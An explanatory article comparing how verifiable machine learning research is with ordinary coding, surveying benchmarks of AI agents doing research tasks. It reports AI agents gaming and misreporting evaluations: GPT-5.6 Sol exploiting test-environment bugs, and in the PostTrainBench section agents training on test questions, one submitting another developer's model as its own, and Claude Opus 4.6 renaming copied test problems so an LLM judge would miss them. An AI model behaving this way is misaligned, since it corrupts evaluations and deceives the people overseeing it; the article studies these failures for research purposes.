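# How verifiable machine learning research is compared with ordinary coding

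## What makes coding checkable, and what machine learning research involves

In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a program until it does well on example data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. Machine learning researchers look for better ways to do this, and their work produced today's AI systems. They do nearly all of it in code. AI systems quickly became good at writing code, partly because a computer can check much of it by running it. If much of machine learning research can be checked the same way, AI systems might soon do most of it themselves and so speed up their own improvement. If only some parts can, how much they speed it up would depend on which parts.

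Fixing a software bug and testing a new method for training language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) both consist mostly of writing code and waiting for a machine. Suppose the bug is that a software library crashes when a user gives it an empty list, and a programmer has already written a test that reproduces the crash. The job is then to change the code until that test passes and the library's few thousand older tests still pass. The person fixing the bug knows within minutes whether the tests pass, but the person testing the training method may still be unsure after a month whether it makes the models better. Five questions help explain this difference.

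1. Is there a score fixed beforehand? A fixed score is a number that a computer works out by a rule set before the work starts. The bug has one, the count of passing tests. "Better" is not a number, so somebody has to pick one for the training method, and that somebody is often the researcher who hopes the method works.
2. What does one check cost, and how long does it take? The library's tests might run in a minute on a laptop. To check the method, the researcher has to train at least two models, one with it and one without. That takes compute, meaning computing power, which the field often counts in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). A toy model may need a few GPU-hours and a leading commercial model needs millions.
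3. Does the same work get the same score twice? Software tests nearly always do this. A training run starts from random numbers, and changing the seed, the number that fixes those random choices, shifts the result slightly, so a small gain may be luck.
4. Does the score measure what people want? A passing test shows that one crash is gone. It doesn't show that the next programmer will understand the repair. In the same way, a model that does better on exam questions may be no better at helping anybody.
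5. How easily can someone game it? Gaming the score, also called reward hacking, means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. A programmer could write code that recognises the test's exact input and returns the expected answer. A researcher could let test questions leak into the training data, perhaps without noticing.

Call work checkable when a procedure fixed beforehand can establish its success cheaply, quickly and reliably. The bug fix comes close to that.

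### Why checks matter to AI progress

Developers rely on checks while they train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. This works only if the rule separates good attempts from bad ones.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a general argument on this in a November 2025 essay that Simon Willison (2025) quotes at length. Developers of neural networks specify an objective and let an automatic search find a program that meets it. Karpathy argued that the best predictor of whether AI will do a task well is therefore whether it can practise the task. The task has to be resettable (a new attempt can start from scratch), efficient (many attempts are practical) and rewardable (attempts can be scored automatically). Bug fixing has all three properties. Testing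 a training method is just as easy to reset, but each attempt requires a training run. Karpathy's review of the year, which Willison (2025) also excerpted, described training on automatically checkable rewards as the major new stage added to model building in 2025. Models trained this way on mathematics and code puzzles learned to break problems into intermediate steps.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, had put a similar idea into a slogan in July 2025. "Verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

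- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions, and doesn't just pass or fail them.

This law is loose, since nobody has a unit of verifiability. Wei's main evidence is that virtually all the popular benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) of the previous ten years were easy to check and that AI had solved most of them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular. Because the record consists almost entirely of checkable tasks, it shows that AI systems get good at those but provides little evidence of how much more slowly they improve at others.

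Wei's requirement that a check track quality also combines two separate issues. A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. And a score that tracks quality before training may stop doing so once a model is rewarded for it, which is why gaming is a separate question above.

Wei's observation that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance is more useful for the comparison with research. Reading a stranger's code to see whether it works is tedious, but once someone has written thorough test cases, checking any number of solutions takes moments. A good part of what makes code checkable is therefore work that people did beforehand. For other tasks, checking a solution takes much longer than proposing one. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to learn whether it is good for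 people.

Checks also matter after an AI model has been trained, when it works as an agent, running code and using tools in steps with little or no human help. An agent working on the bug can run the tests, read the error message, change a line and run the tests again, fifty times if necessary, before a person looks at the result. An agent working on the training method has to wait for a training run each time it repeats this loop.

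### Where coding resists checking

Coding is only partly checkable, as the history of SWE-bench Verified, its best-known benchmark, illustrates. The benchmark consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets the text of a real issue report and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. It succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests required a function name that the issue report never mentions, so correct repairs failed. In another, the tests covered two bugs that the report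 left out. At least 82 of the 500 problems have such flaws, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce some of the original repairs or problem texts from memory, because these had been in their training data.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some of those tasks had the opposite fault, with tests that covered so little that incomplete work could pass.

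Even when the tests are sound, a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, may reject work that passes them. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that four maintainers judged 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from clumsy style to failing to solve the problem. Maintainers' judgements are noisy. The four also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had in fact accepted, without knowing which changes were human-written, and approved only 68% of them. The "roughly half" figure is adjusted for this. The agents got one attempt each and could not respond to comments, and the newest model in the sample dates from 2025, so the figure is better evidence of the gap between passing tests and being accepted than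 of how current models perform.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn the maintainer's judgment into a fixed score. Maintainers of well-known projects write the tasks and specify what they would accept. Ordinary tests check the code's behaviour. The grading software also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, and checks that the agent left unrelated files alone. A language model reviews the style. Each task's writer then tries to get a bad solution past the grader, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, and writes a good but unusual solution to see whether it wrongly fails. Experts can therefore make much of the judgment in coding checkable, but this process takes more than 40 hours per task. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, October 2026) added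 harder tasks and stricter requirements, many of which an agent has to infer, such as repairing the same bug where it also occurs in neighbouring code. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

### How researchers train and evaluate a model

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to give every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the text so far. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its error at that position is −log *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is one half, and about 2.3 when *p* is one tenth. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the error, then moves on to more text. The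 validation loss is the average error on text the model was not trained on, and lower is better.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but is not much use for anything else. Post-training uses example conversations, ratings of the model's answers and reinforcement learning to turn it into a useful assistant.

Researchers evaluate a model after training, or at intervals during it, by freezing its parameters, giving it tasks and scoring its output. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, so two groups can get different scores from the same model. A researcher who tries a hundred variations on the same benchmark will find one that happens to suit that benchmark, so careful groups keep a hidden test, a set of data or tasks that the researcher does not see and that is used only to confirm results.

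To test the new training method, a researcher might train a small model twice from scratch, once the usual way and once with the new method, using the same data and compute. If the new method gives a lower validation loss, the researcher repeats both runs with other seeds. If the gap survives, the next step is to try a larger model, because scale transfer isn't guaranteed: an improvement on a small model may not help on a much larger one. Validation loss does very well on the five questions up to a point. It is a fixed score that takes little compute to calculate for a finished model, but training the model takes far more. A model that predicts text slightly better also may not be a better assistant after post-training.

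The split between training and evaluation also limits what outsiders can check. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, note that when a group publishes a finished model without its training code, anyone can confirm the score but hardly anyone can tell what data and procedure produced it. They write that scores come out too high when researchers watch the test results during training and stop when they look good, report the best of several runs, or leave out difficult examples. None of these causes a crash or an error message.

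### The six phases of AI research

Training runs and evaluations are the middle of the work. AI researchers interviewed by the research organisation Epoch AI in 2024 described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI Researchers on Automation of AI R&D* reports that they formed hypotheses quickly and that implementing them was the slow part. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the job into more than sixty tasks in six phases, modelled on the database that economists use to split occupations into tasks. It does this because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, and a full list shows which tasks a rising benchmark score doesn't cover.

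The phases are decide (what to work on, and what to continue), design (research ideas and engineering plans), build (code and datasets), run (training runs, evaluations and the hardware they use), analyze (what the experiments and models show) and communicate (findings and decisions). Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, not for how checkable it is. The table's answers are inferences from what each phase produces.

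| Phase | Score fixed beforehand? | Cost and time of one check | Same score twice? | Measures what people want? | Easy to game? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide | No | Months of work | No way to rerun it | No score to judge | Yes, by hindsight |
| Design | Rarely | A whole experiment | Varies with reviewer or seed | Partly | Yes, by favourable comparisons |
| Build | Often | Seconds to hours | Mostly | Partly; silent errors get through | Sometimes |
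| Run | Mostly | Little, while the run is under way | Mostly | Yes for a healthy run, no for a worthwhile one | Less than elsewhere |
| Analyze | For the numbers, not for their meaning | Minutes to recompute, a new run to repeat | Varies with seed | Partly | Yes, by selection |
| Communicate | No | Minutes to days of reading | Reviewers differ | Partly | Yes, by persuasive writing |

Building research code is the part of machine learning research most like fixing a bug. The code has functions to test and speeds to measure. If the method for scoring the final result is also set in advance, as it is for the research tasks in the benchmark RE-Bench, an agent can iterate on the code much as it does on a bug. But errors can be silent. If test examples get into the training data, the program still runs, the model still trains, and the score goes up.

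Much of the run phase is operations work. Epoch AI divides it into watching runs in progress, keeping large groups of machines healthy, and keeping the models that serve the public stable. An uncaught fault can waste a large run, but whether a fault has occurred can mostly be checked, because the signals are clear (a machine has failed, the loss has jumped) and monitoring software already records them.

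Analysis is easy to check in some ways and hard in others. Hicsonmez and colleagues want authors to give reviewers the model's outputs along with the code that scores them. In their test, five experienced reviewers took about five minutes to check a short script and between 45 minutes and an hour to check a longer one. This check is quick, but it establishes only whether the arithmetic is right. The output files could be forged, and they don't show why the method worked. Starting again from the published description takes far more work and often fails. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite an attempt by the researcher Edward Raff to rebuild 255 papers without the original code, which succeeded for 63.5% of them.

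Write-ups make research harder still to check, because readers see only what the author chose to include. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out research automatically. Developers released code for 83% of the systems, but released the seeds or step-by-step records that would let someone reproduce a run for only 38%. The survey also ranks the kinds of evidence behind a research claim, with formal proof at the top, executable tests below it, human judgment well down and a model's own opinion at the bottom. By that ranking, a well-argued report on its own is much weaker evidence than a passing test suite.

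A research design, like the diet in Wei's example, is quicker to propose than to test. Proposing a change to a training method takes an afternoon, but finding out whether it was a good idea means building it, running it and analysing the results. Checking a design once therefore takes as much work as the three phases after it. Reviewers can give an opinion sooner, but it may not be reliable.

The decision about what to work on is even harder to check. A research group that spends half a year on one line of work never finds out what another would have produced, and a good result may be due as much to luck as to research taste, the skill of choosing well when no rule gives the answer.

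OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence of where agents work. It sorts the output of the company's researchers' coding agents by Epoch AI's phases. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This roughly fits verifier's law, but volume of text is a poor measure here because a decision that directs months of work may fit in a paragraph. OpenAI's own statement that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue is firmer evidence. The company also expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

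## Research tasks that come with a fixed score

Machine learning research is most like fixing a bug when someone has already chosen the number to improve. One of the simplest examples is autoresearch, a small open-source project that Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, in which an agent works overnight to improve the training of a small language model. The project has three main files. The first prepares the training text and measures the result, and the agent may not change it. The second holds the whole training program, including the model's design and the rule that adjusts its parameters, and the agent may change any of it. The third contains instructions in plain English, which a person writes and revises.

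The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It edits the training program, perhaps by adding layers to the model or changing how fast its parameters move.
2. It trains a model from scratch for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up.
3. It reads one number, the model's error on the validation text.
4. If the number has fallen, it keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

The number is a form of validation loss known as bits per byte. Ordinary validation loss averages the error over tokens, which makes it hard to compare models that cut text into tokens of different lengths. Bits per byte divides the total error by the length of the text:

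bits per byte = (sum of −log₂ *p* over all tokens) ÷ (number of bytes in the text)

As before, *p* is the probability of the actual next token. A byte is about one character of English.

According to the tutorial *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, 126 experiments run overnight on one H100, a chip that AI developers commonly use for training, lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. That is a 2.8% drop after about ten and a half hours of training. The changes also helped a model with twice as many layers, cutting its training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80 on a public leaderboard for reaching the level of GPT-2 (OpenAI's model from 2019). The leaderboard result is better evidence because the larger model played no part in the search. The agent had checked its edits against the same validation text 126 times, so some of those it kept may have lowered the score by luck.

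Autoresearch does well on most of the questions that separate the bug from the training method. The score is defined in advance, a check takes five minutes on one chip, and the agent can't edit the code that computes the score. But the five-minute limit favors changes that help early in training over changes that help only after a day. The best settings may also differ between chips, because a faster chip fits more training into the five minutes.

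### Agents against human experts

Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RE-Bench*, set up a larger contest of this kind between agents and people. Their benchmark, which METR built, has seven tasks, or environments:

- speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data);
- write a faster kernel, a small program that does the heavy arithmetic on the chip;
- repair a language model with a corrupted embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers;
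- use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one;
- build a language model without some of the usual mathematical operations;
- fine-tune GPT-2 to answer questions;
- write a scaffold that gets a model to solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust.

Each participant, human or AI, got a working but improvable starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 chips, and a way to score progress. The raw scores come in different units, so METR put them on a common scale:

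normalised score = (raw score − starting score) ÷ (reference score − starting score)

The starting solution scores 0, and a strong reference solution prepared by the benchmark's makers scores 1. If the starting solution earned 40 raw points and the reference 60, an attempt that earned 55 would score 0.75. A participant who beats the reference scores above 1.

The human results come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. They scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%, so the tasks were feasible but not easy. The agents used OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two scaffolds. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

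These budgets are totals across separate attempts, and only the best attempt counts. Thirty-two human hours can mean four experts working eight hours each, and eight agent hours can mean sixteen half-hour attempts. This rule suits the agents, which are fast and erratic. Wijk and colleagues found that most agent solutions scored close to zero, but agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts and occasionally found a very good one. On the kernel task, both models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

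If each attempt independently has a chance *q* of producing something good, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of twenty on average therefore has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts. If the task has a fixed score, a computer can then identify the good attempt without human effort. Otherwise, a person has to read all sixteen reports, fifteen of which may be worthless, and some of the worthless ones will be persuasive.

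The experts' lead at longer budgets was over models from 2024, which are now far out of date. METR later pooled RE-Bench with other software tasks to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR put the next strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. The experts on RE-Bench had eight hours, so current agents probably match them at that budget, but the comparison is indirect because the horizon averages over many kinds of task.

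Time horizons also require a pass or a fail on every task. RE-Bench gives a continuous score, so someone has to choose a pass threshold, which discards information. With a threshold of 0.6, an agent that scores 0.55 on every attempt has a pass rate of 0%. An agent that scores 0 nine times out of ten and 1.5 the tenth time has a pass rate of 10%, although its average score is less than a third of the first agent's. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would raise the first agent's pass rate to 100% with no change in what it can do. The 1.5 may be what matters for research, since a laboratory needs to find a better kernel only once, but a 0.61 would count the same toward the pass rate.

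Cheating makes pass rates even harder to interpret. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), summarises METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies unusually often. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts, and METR did not consider the result a robust measurement.

### Faster code and rerun papers

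AI models' clearest lead over people is on a test that closely resembles ordinary programming, which Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. The model gets a program that trains a small AI model and must make that program run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

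The "52 times" figure depends partly on how slow the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. It recommends comparing models with each other and with the human on the same starting code. The choice of unit also affects how the progress looks. If the original program took 100 minutes, Opus 4's version would take about 33, the human's 25 and Mythos Preview's just under 2. The human's version removes 75% of the running time and Mythos Preview's removes 98%, but Mythos Preview's allows 13 times as many experiments per day of computing as the human's. The number of experiments is the relevant measure for research, as long as this code's running time limits how many can be run.

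This task avoids most of what makes research hard to check. The agent has to make the same training procedure run faster, which can be checked by timing it and running a set of tests. It doesn't have to show that a new training method produces better models.

CORE-Bench is also easy to check, in this case because the answers already exist. The model receives a published paper's original code and data and has to get the same results by running them again. Anthropic reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. (Saturation often happens somewhat below 100%, because most benchmarks contain some faulty questions.) Installing old software and working out which script produces which table is tedious, so an agent that does it reliably will save researchers a lot of time. But it is much easier than rebuilding a paper without the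 original code, as Edward Raff tried to do.

### OpenAI's self-improvement tests

OpenAI combines several fixed-score research tasks into an internal index of how well a model can do AI research. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher on the index than GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.6 system card describes five tests of this kind.

| Test | What the agent does | What the score measures |
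| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal Research Debugging | Finds and resolves real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Writes kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed against a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Gets a small language model to a target loss sooner | Share of the baseline training time removed |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Post-trains a small model in five hours | Share of the gap to the official model closed |
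| MLE-Bench Revised | Solves 72 problems in the style of machine learning competitions | Rank against a set of strong solutions |

The card describes the tests but doesn't give their weights in the index, so a rise of 16.2 points could come from a large gain on one test or moderate gains on all five. Outsiders also can't rerun the debugging test, which uses OpenAI's experiments, and can't easily repeat the kernel test, which uses OpenAI's hardware.

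One of the five tests, on debugging, uses 41 bugs that came up in actual research, each of which took experienced OpenAI researchers between hours and days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This was a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" self-improvement capability in its risk framework.

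OpenAI can score agents on these bugs only because a person has already found each cause. The researcher who first investigated the broken experiment had no answer to compare with, and may not have been sure there was a bug at all. The test therefore leaves out the errors that nobody ever noticed, which are the most dangerous ones in research. A score of 78% is strong evidence that an agent can find a fault that researchers already suspect, but much weaker evidence that it would realise that a plausible result is wrong.

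The score on the NanoGPT test is the share of the baseline training time that a solution saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too. OpenAI cautions that improving a small training setup doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and operate a training run at the scale of its leading models.

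### Training models against a hidden test

Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, which the evaluation company updated in October 2026, covers four research tasks and scores three of them on a hidden test. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

The language-model training task is autoresearch on a larger budget. The agent starts with a simple training program and has 24 hours on one H100, with no internet access. It can test its ideas on a development set as often as time allows. Vals AI then uses the submitted program to train a model from scratch three times, for 30 minutes each, with seeds the agent has not used. The final score is the median of the three runs on text the agent has never seen. This deals with two of the weaknesses in the simpler loop, since the agent can't benefit from a lucky seed or from an edit that happens to suit the development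 text.

All 27 models listed improved on the starting score of 1.3699 bits per byte. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 0.8232, ahead of the human reference of 0.85, and two other models also beat the reference. However, the human figure comes from a 2019 paper that used a different training and evaluation setup. The strongest submissions relied on components such as RoPE, RMSNorm and SwiGLU, which are standard in modern language models. An agent that knows the last several years of published research has a considerable advantage over people writing in 2019. The result shows that agents can choose, combine and tune known techniques very well under a tight budget, but it doesn't show that they can invent new ones.

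The number of experiments an agent ran didn't predict its result. GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials and finished behind most of the field with 0.9475, while Claude Fable 5.1 recorded 47 and did better, with 0.8536. Vals AI attributes the differences to which ideas the agents tested, how long they trained each one, and how carefully they picked the final program. Even with a fixed score, part of the work is choosing what to try.

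Another of the four tasks is to compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia as far as possible, and its check is almost impossible to dispute. The decompressed file has to match the original byte for byte, and the size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so the agent gains nothing by hiding the text inside the program. Compression is closely related to language modelling, because a program that predicts the next character well needs fewer bits to record it. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 1.2505 bits per byte, slightly worse than the 1.2435 reached by the reference, a specialised compression program called NNCP.

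Agents did worse on a task with a noisier score. They had to improve the scaffold around a fixed language model that graded web applications, so that its verdicts agreed more often with human ones. During the work, the agents saw only their overall agreement on 12 applications, and the final test used 24 others. The best agent reached 81.5% agreement, while the two human graders who agreed most with each other reached 93.6%. Qwen 3.8 Max found that identical scaffolds could get noticeably different scores, and began resubmitting an unchanged version alongside each new one to measure the difference. GPT-6 Astra picked a scaffold that looked better in development but reached only 67.8% on the hidden applications.

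These results fall in the order that verifier's law would predict, with agents closest to the reference where the check is most exact. But the references differ in kind. One is a model from an old paper, another is a compression program, and another is the agreement between two people, so an agent that falls short of the last may perform no worse than one that matches the first.

### Post-training a model

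Post-training is harder to automate than a five-minute training run because the agent has to choose the training data as well as the training method. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base model (one that has been through pre-training only), one H100 chip, ten hours and internet access. The agent had to raise the model's score on a particular benchmark, and it got no starting code or training data. The study paired four small base models with seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations, and chip time for the full set cost up to about $840.

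Agents could use any method except training on the test questions or submitting somebody else's model. Another language model read each agent's code for signs of cheating, and any run it flagged received the base model's score.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5%, and the official versions, which the models' developers had post-trained themselves, averaged 51.1%, so the agent got about a third of the way from base model to official model. Its score is much less impressive compared with few-shot prompting, because the base models averaged 18.1% without any training when the researchers put a few worked examples in front of each question.

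| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples | Post-trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
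| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Base models often fail these tests because they give the answer in the wrong form. The smallest scored 8.5% on the multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score 25%. Much of the agents' gain therefore came from teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers, and a few examples in the prompt do much of that without any training. The average weights each benchmark by 1 ÷ (official score − base score), so a benchmark counts for more if official post-training improves its score less. With those weights, the agent's entire lead over few-shot prompting comes from function calling (producing a correctly formed request to a software tool). On the other six benchmarks combined, the agent was slightly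 behind.

Agents did beat the official models in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. But Google was building a general assistant, while the agent could sacrifice the model's other abilities. The fixed score covers only function calling, so it wouldn't reflect any such loss.

That agent also broke the rules more often on this benchmark than on any other. The public function-calling dataset has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it, apparently by mistake. Other violations were clearly deliberate. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts at training, submitted the official model as its own work. Claude Opus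 4.6 copied coding problems from the test and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot.

The judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6 in 12 of its 84 runs, more than any other agent. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and was never flagged. Cheating can also be hard to tell from ordinary research. Claude Opus 4.6 studied which function-calling questions its model got wrong and wrote training examples to fix those errors. This would be normal practice with a development set, but it counts as contamination here because the questions were the test. Since the judge is itself a language model, it may have missed some violations and flagged some runs that broke no rules.

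Scores have risen since the original study, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored only 9.9%. LLM Stats listed MiniMax M3 at 37.1% in June 2026, and AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* listed Kimi K3 at 36.6% in August. Rank and colleagues had expected agents to reach around 30% fairly easily by fixing instructions and formats, and thought that going much further would probably take reinforcement learning, learning from a stronger model's answers, or new methods. The later models have passed 30% but are still well short of 51.1%. The software around the model also matters a lot. GLM-4.7 did no better than an untouched base model in the original study, but Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench* lists it at 31.9% in May 2026 using a method called ANDES.

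The last of the four tasks in the Vals index is a harder post-training task. Agents try to make a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, better at financial analysis, which involves looking up information with tools over many steps. They had 30 hours on sixteen chips and 27 sample questions, and the resulting models were scored on a hidden test of 126 more. The original model scored 35.4%. Only 7 of the 27 agents improved on that, and 18 made the model worse. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved the best result, 44.5%, while a stronger commercial model used as a reference scored 59.4%.

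The successful agents used different methods. Claude Opus 5 found that the model left out a required argument in about 84% of its early search requests, wrote training examples to correct that fault, and scored 42.2%. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two new versions of the model but discarded both because they used the tools better without giving better answers. It submitted the original model with improved written instructions and scored 40.0%. GPT-6 Astra trained and blended several versions that did better on narrow exercises in arithmetic and financial modelling, but its final score was 35.5%, almost exactly the same as the original model's.

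These agents were given a fixed score at the end but had little way to measure their progress before then. Twenty-seven sample questions are too few to tell a small improvement from noise, so each agent had to devise its own intermediate tests, and many devised bad ones. The programmer with the empty-list bug never has this problem, because he or she can use the same test to guide the work and to decide whether it is finished.

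### From a fixed score to real training runs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the loop beyond benchmarks. A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Language models then propose changes, and the system runs and scores each new version and builds on the best ones. Autoresearch follows a single line of edits, but AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, so an approach that isn't currently the best can still lead to a better program later. Rank and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as evidence that this kind of search can produce algorithmic discoveries.

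One of the programs AlphaEvolve worked on was part of a kernel for multiplying matrices, an operation that takes up much of the computing in a language model. The kernel has to split each large multiplication into blocks that fit the chip, and the best way to split it depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a better splitting rule, with the measured running time as its score. Google DeepMind reported that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut the total training time of its Gemini models by 1%. The second figure is smaller because the kernel accounts for only part of a training run. A 1% saving is modest, but it came on top of a rule that Google's own experts had designed, and it applied to the training of a leading commercial model. A faster kernel does the same multiplication as before, so the engineers could test the new rule by comparing the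 kernel's outputs and timing it, without training a second Gemini.

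## What a research score leaves out

The engineers who tested AlphaEvolve's rule wanted a faster kernel, so running time was the obvious score. Most research questions don't have such an obvious score. One question in AI safety, for instance, is how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. This is hard to study directly because supervisors can't mark answers they don't know themselves.

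Researchers therefore study a small-scale version of the problem, called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model stands in for the people and a stronger model for the system they supervise. The weak model labels training examples, some incorrectly, and the strong model learns from those labels. Researchers then measure how close the strong model comes to the accuracy it would have reached with correct labels.

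### Nine agents and one number

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described a team of agents that worked on this problem at Anthropic. Their score is the share of the gap that a method recovers, and it has the same form as RE-Bench's normalised score:

performance gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75, because it closes 15 of the 20 percentage points between them. A method that leaves the strong model less accurate than the weak model gets a negative score.

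Every step from the original question to this number leaves something out. A small language model probably makes different mistakes from a person, and a strong model may find the small model's mistakes easier to overcome. The supervised tasks are reduced to two-way judgements about which of two chatbot replies people preferred, or whether a maths solution or a piece of code is right. Dividing by the gap hides its size, since a method that gains 3 points out of a possible 4 also scores 0.75. Computing the ceiling and marking the result require correct labels, but the original question is about cases where nobody knows them.

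In return, the researchers could check results quickly. They chose two small open models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, and a training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task, and the best of these scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

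Each agent had its own workspace and could propose ideas, write code and train models as it liked. The agents shared findings on a forum. To get a score, an agent sent its model's predictions to a server that held the correct labels. One of the resulting methods scored 0.68 by training the strong model first on the examples that the weak model was most confident about, then on all the examples. Another, which Wen and colleagues call "alien", scored 0.75. It keeps the half of the examples whose labels best match how the strong model already groups similar texts.

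The comparison was slightly uneven. The two people were tuning old methods, while the agents started with working versions of those methods and were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit any number of times, so the test set was really a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. A score of 0.97 reached this way needs to be confirmed on other data.

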